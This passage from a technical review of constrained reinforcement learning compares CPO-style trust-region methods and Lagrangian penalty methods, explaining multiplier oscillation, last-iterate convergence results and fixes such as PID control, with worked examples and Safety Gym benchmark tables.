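| Hopper | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| RacecarCircle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| PointGoal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| PointPush | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| CarButton | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO reduced regret by between 70% and 91% on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and by about a third on RacecarCircle. Its reward was within 3% of CPO's on these tasks. Results on the other three navigation tasks hardly changed. C-TRPO's final cost was above the limit on all three, and slightly higher than CPO's on PointGoal and CarButton, though the confidence intervals overlap widely.

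According to Milosevic and colleagues, C-TRPO reduces cost overshoot because it makes oscillations around the limit slower and less frequent. The mechanism makes this explanation plausible, but regret can't confirm it because it measures only cost above the limit. A run whose cost swings between 5 and 25 has no regret, whereas one whose cost stays at 26 accumulates regret throughout. Measuring how often the cost crossed the limit and how far it moved each time would have tested the explanation directly.

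Hysteresis might produce its own swings. Once the cost exceeds 25, the algorithm pushes it down to 20, and optimising for reward may then gradually raise it back to 25. This cycle would be slow and mostly below the limit, and so safer than CPO's, but the final policy would still depend on when training stopped.

Milosevic and colleagues ran CPO and C-TRPO with and without hysteresis on all eight tasks to separate the effects of the barrier and the hysteresis. Hysteresis made both algorithms safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. But C-TRPO without hysteresis had lower regret than CPO with it. The barrier therefore seems to matter more, though adding hysteresis to existing CPO code is an easy partial remedy.

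At a cost limit of 15, *SB-TRPO* found that C-TRPO earned more reward than CPO on all four tasks when episodes with a violation counted as zero. On Car Circle, 69% of C-TRPO's episodes had no cost, compared with 54% of CPO's, but CPO had slightly more cost-free episodes on the Push and Goal tasks. At a limit of zero, C-TRPO lost its advantage, and its rewards were negative on five of seven tasks. The margin is never positive at that limit, so the barrier never takes effect. The recovery threshold, which is 80% of the limit, is also zero, so C-TRPO spends most of its training in recovery.

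### Three ways to avoid a recovery phase

CPO and C-TRPO both switch between increasing reward and only lowering cost, and every switch abruptly changes the direction of the policy's updates. Three later methods use a single update rule throughout.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) replaced the barrier with a penalty in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, C3PO, adds one term to the standard PPO method, so it needs no matrix calculations. It chooses each new policy by maximising

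$$F_R - P\,\max\big(0,\; F - \min(m,\, wm)\big), \qquad 0 < w < 1,$$

where $F_R$ is the forecast change in reward and $P$ is the weight of the penalty. PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive for large changes in action probabilities, takes the place of the trust region.

In the experiments $w$ was 0.05, so an update could use 5% of the remaining margin before the penalty started. A policy with a cost of 5 could add 1 hazard step without penalty, and one with a cost of 24 could add only 0.05. If every update uses its full allowance, the margin halves about every 14 updates and never quite reaches zero. When a policy is over the limit, $m$ is negative and $\min(m, wm)$ equals $m$, so the penalty applies until the forecast cost is back at the limit, which is a cut of 6 for a policy with a cost of 31. Reward still counts during this time.

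The penalty is "exact", meaning a large enough finite $P$ gives the same solution as a strict constraint. If one extra unit of cost can add at most 3 units of reward, any $P$ above 3 makes the penalty for exceeding the allowance larger than the reward gained. C3PO doesn't have to learn $P$ from past violations, as a Lagrangian method does with its penalty weight, so it avoids one source of oscillation.

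Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO on the same eight tasks, again with five seeds and a limit of 25. Its final cost was below the limit on six of them, often well below: 15.0 on Ant, 9.9 on Hopper and 1.2 on Humanoid. It was 37.9 on PointGoal, and on CarButton it was 53.4, more than twice the limit and well above CPO's 33.5. Among the algorithms that Milosevic and colleagues list alongside CPO, C3PO also earned the most reward on both these tasks, so it seems to have traded safety for reward there. Limiting the forecast rise to 5% of the margin can't keep the cost below the limit if the forecasts are consistently too low.

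Such rankings are uncertain. C-TRPO's final cost on PointGoal was 23.3 in the C3PO paper, below the limit, and 29.6 in the C-TRPO paper, above it, although the same team ran both tests with five seeds each. Differences of a few units between methods on a single task may therefore mean very little.

SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) is for problems where any cost is unacceptable. The two-state example from *SB-TRPO* showed that CPO can get stuck when the cost limit is zero, because its recovery steps teach the agent to avoid a place where it could have learned to act safely. SB-TRPO therefore requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible reduction in cost, 75% in the main experiments, and leaves the rest of the step for improving reward.

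In practice, SB-TRPO calculates two trust-region steps, one that raises reward fastest and one that lowers cost fastest, and mixes them. Suppose the cost step would lower the forecast cost by 4 and the reward step would raise it by 1. If the update must achieve 75% of the cost step's reduction, it has to lower the forecast cost by 3. A mixture of 80% cost step and 20% reward step does this, since $0.8 \times (-4) + 0.2 \times 1 = -3$. If the reward step alone lowered the forecast cost by 3 or more, SB-TRPO would use it unchanged.

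With exact costs and a finite number of states and actions, any share below 100% leads to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. A share of 100% guarantees only the lowest cost, and when the limit is zero, it makes the update the same as CPO's.

*SB-TRPO* compared the methods on seven tasks, with five seeds, 20 million steps and a limit of zero for CPO:

| Task | Reward, CPO | Reward, SB-TRPO | Cost, CPO | Cost, SB-TRPO |
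|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 | 7.5 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Point Push | −1.6 | 0.43 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Car Push | −1.4 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 14 |
| Point Goal | −1.5 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 18 |
| Car Goal | −0.89 | 2.1 | 13 | 18 |
| Hopper | 880 | 860 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Swimmer | −3.8 | 49 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

SB-TRPO was clearly better than CPO on Car Circle, where it earned nearly eight times the reward at a lower cost. On the Push and Goal tasks, it made useful progress where CPO made none, but its cost was higher. A robot that hardly moves towards its goal meets few hazards, so CPO's lower cost there doesn't show that it steered around them well.

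SB-TRPO does not eliminate swings either. On Car Circle, policies that had almost reached zero cost sometimes temporarily violated the limit again. *SB-TRPO* attributes this to the update ignoring how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. When the cost is zero, its gradient is also zero, so the next update optimises reward alone and may make the policy unsafe. C-TRPO's barrier is designed to prevent this, but it needs a positive limit, and SB-TRPO doesn't support arbitrary positive limits.

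Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined an exact penalty with a trust region in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, FCPO, allows the forecast cost to exceed the limit but penalises the excess. If the limit is 25 and the forecast is 31, the penalty is 6 times a fixed weight. Every update then has a solution, even when the policy starts far over the limit, so FCPO needs no recovery step.

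The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes it hard to optimise directly. FCPO uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into easier ones and solves them in turn. It improves the policy for a given target cost, sets how far that target may exceed the limit, then adjusts a multiplier based on the remaining gap between forecast and target. It repeats this cycle several times on each batch. An idealised version never increases a violation from one update to the next, but the practical algorithm, like CPO, loses its guarantee because it uses a trust region to take larger steps.

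Sun and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on eight tasks for 10 million steps. They then ran trained policies on ten different seeds and always chose the policy's preferred action instead of drawing one at random. The table gives the mean cost and standard deviation in this test, again with a limit of 25:

| Task | CPO | FCPO |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 15.0 ± 59.2 | 13.7 ± 23.2 |
| CarCircle | 64.7 ± 51.1 | 16.1 ± 31.0 |
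| PointGoal | 26.5 ± 26.1 | 29.8 ± 26.0 |
| CarGoal | 30.3 ± 32.0 | 31.4 ± 31.4 |
| Ant | 14.3 ± 5.7 | 17.1 ± 8.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.0 ± 5.8 | 5.1 ± 2.2 |
| Swimmer | 26.7 ± 1.5 | 19.4 ± 5.7 |
| Humanoid | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 5.9 ± 7.8 |

FCPO met the cost limit on six of the eight tasks and CPO on four, and FCPO earned more reward on all eight. The CarCircle comparison is doubtful because CPO's figures match P3O's in every digit, probably through a copying error. On the two Goal tasks FCPO was no safer than CPO. CPO's cost on PointCircle had a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 59, which implies that most episodes had little cost and a few had a great deal.

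Switching off the random choice of actions changed the policies considerably. FCPO's cost on HalfCheetah was about 24 at the end of training but 5 in the test, and on Humanoid it fell from about 24 to 6. On PointCircle its reward doubled from about 48 to 96. The change mostly happened to lower the cost here, but the limit applied to the policy with random actions, so nothing guaranteed that the version without them would be safe.

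Sun and colleagues' experiments give little evidence that FCPO removes swings that CPO had. They found that FCPO's training curves were smoother than those of the other methods and varied less between runs. The contrast was sharpest with FOCOPS, whose cost on the two Circle tasks sometimes jumped above 100. But CPO's curves were also stable and rarely exceeded the limit after the early exploration. Its main weaknesses were low reward and a running time 22% to 32% longer. FCPO's results changed little when the penalty weight varied from 5 to 40, but its training cost on PointGoal and CarGoal was above the limit at every setting, which looks more like bias than oscillation.

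### Which errors remain

A stricter cost limit offsets a constant bias but does not change the size of the swings. PCPO and C-TRPO reduce forecast errors near the limit by taking shorter steps where reward and cost conflict. C3PO does much the same by limiting how much of the remaining margin each update can use. PCPO, C3PO, SB-TRPO and FCPO remove CPO's abrupt switch to a phase that ignores reward.

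None of these changes corrects a wrong cost estimate. C-TRPO, for example, estimates its margin from a batch of episodes. Suppose a policy's true cost is 22 and the batch mean has a standard error of 5.5, as in the earlier example with thirty episodes. About 29% of batches will then put the cost above the limit of 25 and start an unnecessary recovery. A policy with a true cost of 28 will appear to be within the limit equally often, and C-TRPO will then base its trust region on a margin that doesn't exist.

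Milosevic and colleagues tested this dependence by adding random noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates on the Ant task. Regret grew with the amount of noise, while the final reward fell only slightly. The reward curve would therefore barely show that the cost estimates had got worse.

Estimation error may also explain why these methods fail on some tasks. In the comparisons on PointGoal and CarButton, CPO, PCPO, C-TRPO and C3PO all finished above the cost limit, except for C-TRPO's second result on PointGoal. Both tasks have shuffled layouts and rare costs, which make the mean cost hard to estimate. C-TRPO's largest gains came on speed-limit tasks, where the layout does not change. If estimation error keeps the cost too high on the navigation tasks, larger batches or better critics should help more there than another change to the update, but none of these experiments varied both the quality of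 the estimates and the update.

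## Why do learned penalties oscillate, and does the final policy settle?

Penalty methods can oscillate even when every cost estimate is exact, because the multiplier on cost reacts late. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is highest just as the cost gets back to the limit. The policy then keeps giving up reward although it is already safe. The multiplier falls while the cost is below the limit, so it is lowest when the cost reaches the limit again, and the cost overshoots before the multiplier has risen enough to stop it.

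This delay may explain why SHAC-Lag's cost kept oscillating in Dai and colleagues' tests despite accurate gradients.

### A cycle with exact costs

Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward and cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.5. The best policy therefore chooses A half the time. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same problem to show how penalty methods fail.

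If $p$ is the probability of A, the expected reward and the expected cost both equal $p$, and the penalised reward is $p - \lambda(p - 0.5)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $1-\lambda$, so the updates are

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta\,(1-\lambda_k), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(p_k - 0.5),$$

where $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are the learning rates of the policy and the multiplier. This is a primal–dual method, which *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) traces back to work by Arrow in 1958. Both updates are zero only at the solution, $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. With both learning rates at 0.1 and a start slightly over the limit, the pair circles this point:

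| Step | $p$ | $\lambda$ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | The cost is too high, so the multiplier rises |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.11 | The cost is right but the penalty is too high, so $p$ keeps falling |
| 32 | 0.38 | 0.99 | The cost is below the limit, so the multiplier keeps falling |
| 47 | 0.50 | 0.87 | The cost is right but the penalty is too low, so $p$ rises |
| 63 | 0.64 | 1.00 | The cycle starts again, further from the solution |

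To see why the circle grows, let $u = p - 0.5$ and $v = \lambda - 1$. The updates become $u_{k+1} = u_k - \eta v_k$ and $v_{k+1} = v_k + \alpha u_k$. Squaring them and adding gives

$$\frac{u_{k+1}^2}{\eta} + \frac{v_{k+1}^2}{\alpha} = (1+\eta\alpha)\left(\frac{u_k^2}{\eta} + \frac{v_k^2}{\alpha}\right),$$

because the two terms in $u_k v_k$ cancel. The distance from the solution, weighted by the learning rates, therefore grows by a factor of exactly $\sqrt{1+\eta\alpha}$ at every step. When the rates are equal, this is the ordinary distance. At 0.1 it grows by 0.5% a step, or 37% per circle. After about 340 steps $p$ reaches the edge of its range and the formula no longer applies. From then on the policy swings between never choosing A and always choosing it.

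Smaller learning rates slow the cycle but don't stop it. At a learning rate of 0.01, a circle takes about 630 steps, and the distance from the solution still grows by 3% each time round. Updating the multiplier with the new policy's cost instead of the old one's stops the circle from growing, but the policy and multiplier still never reach the solution.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, saw the same pattern in a random problem with five states, five actions and episodes of five steps. A larger learning rate made the ordinary primal–dual method oscillate faster, but changing the rate did not make the swings smaller. They had to generate costs that conflicted with the reward, because otherwise a policy can easily meet the limit and the method does not oscillate.

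If the cost limit is close to the highest or lowest possible cost, one of the two goals dominates and the policy settles. Moskovitz and colleagues found that an existing set of test tasks used such extreme limits, which hid the oscillation.

Holding the multiplier fixed at the right value, $\lambda = 1$, does not steer the policy towards $p = 0.5$, because the penalised reward is 0.5 for every $p$. A policy that always chooses A gets the same penalised reward, even though it breaks the limit in every episode.

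### A safe average and an unsafe last policy

Over the 63 steps in the table, $p$ averages 0.500 and $\lambda$ averages 0.994, almost exactly the solution. The average cost is right because the multiplier adds up every past violation. Summing its updates over $K$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(p_k - 0.5) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\alpha K},$$

with equality if the multiplier never hits zero. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess cost shrinks towards zero as training continues, however much individual policies swing.

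Classical guarantees for penalty methods apply to averages of this kind. For example, *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) bounds the average shortfall in reward and the average violation. However, people usually freeze and test the last iterate, the final policy of the training run. In the example, its cost is 0.38 if training stops at step 32 and 0.64 if it stops at step 63. More test episodes would give a more precise estimate of that cost but would not make the policy safer.

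*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also concludes that, in general, you cannot stop a primal–dual method at some step and claim that the current policy is nearly optimal. It proposes to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent is in use, so that behaviour is right on average over time, which means the policy cannot be frozen.

Some older results show that the final policy converges, but only in the limit of infinite training and usually with one learning rate far smaller than the other. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that this kind of convergence can be arbitrarily slow and allows oscillation over any finite training run.

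One way to use the guarantee on the average is to deploy a mixture policy, which picks one of the past policies at random. Its expected cost is close to the limit, but any single pick may be far above it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call this dangerous and add that it requires storing every policy from training. The risk of picking an unsafe policy is more serious than the storage, which is a minor problem for the small networks in Safety Gym because a training run produces only a few hundred policies.

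Averaging the policies themselves doesn't generally work either. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that the states an agent visits depend nonlinearly on its action probabilities. Suppose one policy never enters a room but would always take a costly action inside it, while another always enters and never takes that action. Neither incurs any cost. A policy with the average probabilities enters half the time and takes the costly action on half of those visits, so it incurs the cost a quarter of the time. Averaging neural network parameters is no better, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that it failed even on their two-action problem.

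Müller and colleagues distinguish two measures of violations during training. Weak regret lets a policy below the limit cancel out one above it, while strong regret counts only the amount by which policies exceed it. Milosevic and colleagues use strong regret for cost in their comparisons.

Averaging over seeds can also hide the oscillations. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The average over several runs looked stable, but within a single run the agent alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

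### Adding friction

A pendulum stops swinging because friction removes its energy, and regularisation does something similar for a penalty method. Ding and colleagues add two terms to the penalised reward. One is a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of actions. The other makes the multiplier leak towards zero. With plain gradient steps, the updates in the two-action example become

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta\Big(1-\lambda_k + \tau\ln\frac{1-p_k}{p_k}\Big), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(p_k - 0.5 - \tau\lambda_k),$$

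where $\tau$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The friction has a price, because the pair now comes to rest where $p = 0.5 + \tau\lambda$, slightly above the limit. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this bias but also weakens the friction:

| $\tau$ | Both learning rates | Resting point for $p$ | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.596 | Shrinks by 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.510 | Grows by 0.25% |
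| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.510 | Shrinks by 0.02% |

When $\tau$ is 0.01, the pair still spirals outwards at the larger learning rate. At the smaller rate it settles, but a hundred times more slowly than in the first row.

The same conflict makes the proven rate of convergence slow. Ding and colleagues proved that after about $1/\varepsilon^6$ updates, the last policy of their regularised method has a reward at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible and a cost at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many updates. A slightly stricter limit can remove the remaining violation. In the example with $\tau = 0.01$, a limit of 0.49 makes $p$ settle at exactly 0.5.

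Their proof covers only one constraint. They expected it to extend easily to several, but Müller and colleagues found that extending it required new techniques. The resulting method handles any number of constraints and needs about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ updates to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many updates.

Müller and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and costs. Their agent learns them by exploring, in a small problem with episodes of fixed length. Its strong regret after $K$ episodes grows at most in proportion to $K^{0.93}$, so the average excess per episode eventually vanishes, but by this bound halving it could take roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. In simulations with hand-picked settings, the method did much better than the bound, and its oscillations died away while those of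 the ordinary method continued.

### Anticipating the next change

Optimistic methods compensate for the delay by extrapolating each gradient from the last two, using $2g_k - g_{k-1}$ in place of $g_k$. If the multiplier has just risen from 1.04 to 1.05, the policy update uses 1.06. The policy therefore starts to react before the multiplier has finished rising, and eases off earlier. In the two-action example with learning rates of 0.1, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 0.5% a step instead of growing by 0.5%.

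The policy's update and the multiplier's update both have to be optimistic. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that in some problems, training doesn't settle if only one of them is. This is inconvenient because changing only the multiplier's update would let engineers keep a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for the policy.

The ReLOAD paper proves that the last iterate of its method converges. The proof treats the agent's choice as a distribution over states and actions, which makes the problem linear. It gives a convergence rate only under an extra condition that the ordinary penalised problem does not meet, and it does not cover versions of the method that update a policy directly or use neural networks.

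Ding and colleagues proved a much faster rate for an optimistic method that does update the policy. In each round, the method takes a provisional step, calculates the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original point. The distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. The proof requires that all the best policies visit states with the same frequencies, and that an episode can start in any state. The factor depends on the problem and may be so close to 1 that progress is very slow.

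In one experiment, the ordinary method oscillated, so its last policy broke the limit. The optimistic method barely oscillated and earned the highest reward of the four methods. The regularised method settled at a slightly lower reward.

The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Moskovitz and colleagues added ReLOAD to two existing algorithms, keeping a copy of the previous critic so that they could calculate both gradients from the same data. They tested it on five simulated control tasks with limits on height, speed or joint torque, using eight seeds. The score was the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, and ReLOAD finished training with a higher average score than the alternatives. The walker learned to move forwards on its knees, which met the height limit and still did the task. In a game of catch that penalised time on the left of the screen, the agent trained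 with the ordinary method either lingered there or ignored balls that fell on that side. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment and then caught the ball.

The five control tasks were chosen because standard agents oscillate on them, so the results show that optimism can help when oscillation is severe, but not how common severe oscillation is. Even on the two-action problem, some noise remained when a neural network estimated the values.

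### Solving for the policy first

The cycle depends on the policy and the multiplier each adjusting to the other in small steps. Another family of methods instead finds the best policy for the current multiplier before changing the multiplier again.

In the two-action example, this alone would make things worse, because the best policy jumps from always choosing A to never choosing it as $\lambda$ rises past 1. The penalised reward needs some curvature to give a single best policy that changes smoothly with $\lambda$.

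The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues adds this curvature by penalising the square of the violation, with weight $\beta$. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy in the example is $p = 0.5 + (1-\lambda)/\beta$. The multiplier then rises by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(p - 0.5)$, which halves its distance from 1. With $\beta = 10$ and a multiplier starting at zero, successive policies choose A with probabilities 0.6, 0.55, 0.525 and so on, approaching 0.5 without falling below it.

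Dual descent uses an entropy bonus instead. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, find the best policy with the bonus included, measure its cost and move the multiplier accordingly. In the example the best policy is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1 for the multiplier $\lambda$, each round closes about a quarter of the remaining gap once $\lambda$ is near 1. After $\lambda$ settles, the method holds it fixed and solves for the policy one last time, so the tested policy matches the final multiplier.

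Because solving for the policy in every round takes a lot of computation, Lu and colleagues also analysed a version with a single policy update per round, like an ordinary penalty method. If the multiplier moves slowly enough and the first policy is already close to the best one for the first multiplier, each later policy stays close to the best one for its own multiplier. The total work grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with full solutions (ignoring logarithmic factors), $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ with one policy update per round, and $1/\varepsilon^{2.75}$ with two.

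In experiments, the single-update version converged on a two-action problem where the agent may choose the rewarding action at most 30% of the time. The ordinary primal–dual method oscillated on the same problem. The single-update version also converged faster than five earlier methods, including ReLOAD, on grid problems with 21 and 25 states.

### How far the guarantees reach

The table compares the proven rates for small problems in which the algorithm knows the rewards, costs and transitions exactly. The rates again leave out logarithmic factors, except in the optimistic method's rate. All the proofs also assume that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

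| Method | Work for an error of $\varepsilon$ | Extra work to halve the error | Limits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised, Ding and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 times | One |
| Optimistic, Ding and colleagues | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Little | One |
| Regularised, Müller and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times | Several |
| Augmented Lagrangian | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 times | Several |
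| Dual descent, full solution | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times | Several |
| Dual descent, one policy update | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times | Several |

These are upper bounds on the work required, so a method with a poor rate may still do well in practice. The conditions matter at least as much as the rates. The results for the augmented Lagrangian and the optimistic method require every state to be a possible starting state, but the result for dual descent does not. For a Safety Gym robot, meeting this condition would mean sometimes starting an episode at full speed inside a hazard.

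Some of the proofs extend to larger problems, where the policy depends on a fixed set of features of each state and action. These features must represent the value of each action very accurately. For a final error of $\varepsilon$, the proof by Ding and colleagues requires errors in these values to be proportional to $\varepsilon^8$, so halving the final error requires estimates 256 times as accurate. For dual descent, the errors must be proportional to $\varepsilon^4$, so the estimates must be 16 times as accurate.

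None of these rates applies to a neural network trained on sampled episodes, which is how people train policies for Safety Gym. Lu and colleagues ran the augmented Lagrangian method with neural networks on Safety Gymnasium, where it performed comparably to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. This is encouraging for a method whose theory covers the last policy, but it does not show that the final policies were steadier. They leave applying dual descent to large control tasks for future work.

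### Why CPO does not share this cycle

The multiplier cycle occurs only when a penalty weight carries over from one update to the next, and CPO, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, has no such weight. Suppose CPO starts the two-action example at $p = 0.6$ with exact costs and a $\delta$ of 0.01. The trust region lets $p$ move by about 0.07 per update, so a recovery step takes it to 0.53 and the next update takes it to 0.5. It stays there because a higher $p$ would break the limit and a lower $p$ would reduce the reward.

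CPO's oscillations must therefore have other causes, such as noisy cost estimates or poor forecasts. An outdated critic can still delay CPO's response, but changing the rule for the multiplier would not fix that delay.

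## Which adjustments steady a learned penalty in practice?

Penalty methods used in place of CPO suffer from the multiplier's delay, and the guarantees that this delay can be removed do not extend to neural networks. Engineers have therefore looked for simple changes that damp the swings in practice. Most make part of the penalty follow the current cost directly, so the penalty no longer depends only on accumulated violations.

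### PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the multiplier as a controller, like the one that regulates the temperature of an oven. The ordinary update is pure integral control, because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. They added the other two parts of a standard industrial controller, called PID for proportional, integral and derivative. With $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess, the rule is

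$$I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\big).$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strengths of the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, and the running total of cost above the limit is 100 just before the cost jumps from 30 to 35. The integral term then contributes 1.1, the proportional term 1 and the derivative term 0.5, so the multiplier is 2.6. If the cost next falls to 20, the multiplier drops to 0.55, because the integral term is 1.05, the proportional term is −0.5 and the derivative term, which responds only to rising costs, is zero. With the integral term alone,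 the multiplier would have been 1.1 and then 1.05, too weak at first and too strong afterwards.

The proportional term damps the oscillation of the policy and multiplier. Unlike the regularisation of Ding and colleagues, it does not move the point where they settle, because it is zero when the cost equals the limit. In the earlier two-action example with learning rates of 0.1, the distance from the solution grew by 37% per circle. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ shrinks that distance to about 4% of its starting value in one circle. However, $K_P$ has to be larger than the multiplier's learning rate. At $K_P = 0.1$, equal to that rate, the policy and multiplier keep circling the solution at a constant distance.

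Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it on Safety Gym. With the ordinary multiplier, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. On a task where the four-legged Doggo robot presses buttons, proportional control damped the swings at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while the reward stayed high. On a harder goal task, it reduced most oscillations to the noise level for any $K_I$ above 0.0001. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button task and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

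Raising $K_I$ alone also shrank the swings and eventually removed them, but it lowered the reward. With $K_I$ that high, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the policy alternated between increasing reward and avoiding cost. With a moderate $K_I$ and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the robot could keep learning the task.

The proportional and derivative terms also pass on noise. In the earlier example with thirty episodes, a batch mean has a standard error of 5.5 hazard steps, so the difference between two batch means has a standard error of about 7.8. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the inputs to both terms. They measured violations as the total excess cost over training, so their results do not show how a finished policy behaves.

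### Mixed results for PID control

Ding and colleagues compared PID control with their regularised and optimistic methods. PID control barely oscillated, but the policy it produced was far from optimal. In theory it settles at the same point as the ordinary method, so unsuitable gains or slow progress are more likely explanations than a flaw in the method itself. All the methods used a step size of 0.1, which may have suited some better than others.

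*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning. On a task where a car drives to a goal, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian. But the 1% of episodes with the highest costs had costs of at least 83 with PID control and 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian.

The comparison in *CSPO* suggests that the result depends on the task. The set-up was the same as for the CPO results given earlier, with a limit of 25:

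| Task | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Reward, PID | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 | 6.4 | 22.0 | 25.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 | 6.2 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| PointButton | 9.1 | 1.4 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| Ant | 3,134 | 3,190 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 2,798 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| Hopper | 607 | 1,579 | 22.6 | 21.4 |

On the three speed-limit tasks at the bottom, PID control earned at least as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, and sometimes much more. On the navigation tasks it earned less than a third as much. Its robots rarely reached their goals there, even though they drove through nearly as many hazards as the cost budget allowed, so they were not avoiding hazards by standing still.

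Noise may explain this. Shuffled layouts make the mean cost of a batch unreliable, and a proportional term passes that error directly into the penalty. But a 2026 test of frozen policies, described below, found that PID control can do well on PointGoal with another base algorithm and other settings.

### Corrections that grow with the violation

A changing multiplier also changes the length of the policy's steps. The gradient of the penalised reward is $\nabla J_R - \lambda \nabla J_C$. If the reward and cost gradients are equally long and point in the same direction, the combined gradient is eight times as long at $\lambda = 9$ as at $\lambda = 0$. With a fixed learning rate, the policy then takes its longest steps when the penalty is highest. Stooke and colleagues divided the objective by $1+\lambda$ to prevent this. *CSPO* reports that Chen and colleagues (2024) combined PID feedback with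 a policy learning rate that depends on the multiplier, which adds more settings to tune. These adjustments should matter less for TRPO-Lagrangian, which already rescales every step to fit its trust region.

Augmented proximal policy optimisation (APPO), a 2023 method, adds the square of the violation to the penalty. The effective weight on cost becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \sigma\,(\text{forecast cost} - d)\big),$$

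where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the added term. With $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and a limit of 25, the weight is 0 at a forecast cost of 20, 1 at 25 and 2 at 30. The penalty therefore starts before the policy reaches the limit, and it grows immediately if the policy goes over.

This is much like proportional control, except that APPO recalculates the correction as the policy changes within an update. Its equations use $\sigma$ for both the correction and the multiplier's learning rate. In the two-action example, equal values are the borderline case, where the policy and multiplier keep circling. The experiments in *CSPO* avoided equal values by using 0.2 for the correction and 0.035 for the learning rate.

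CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) adjusts the correction to how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. If $g$ is the forecast excess, the effective weight is

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the excess that the correction should remove. To see why the slope matters, compare a gradient of length 2 with one of length 12. The same extra penalty changes the cost 36 times as much in the second case, so a penalty that suits the flat region badly overshoots in the steep one. Dividing by the squared length cancels this difference. If the cost is 6 over the limit and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the correction aims to remove 3 in both cases.

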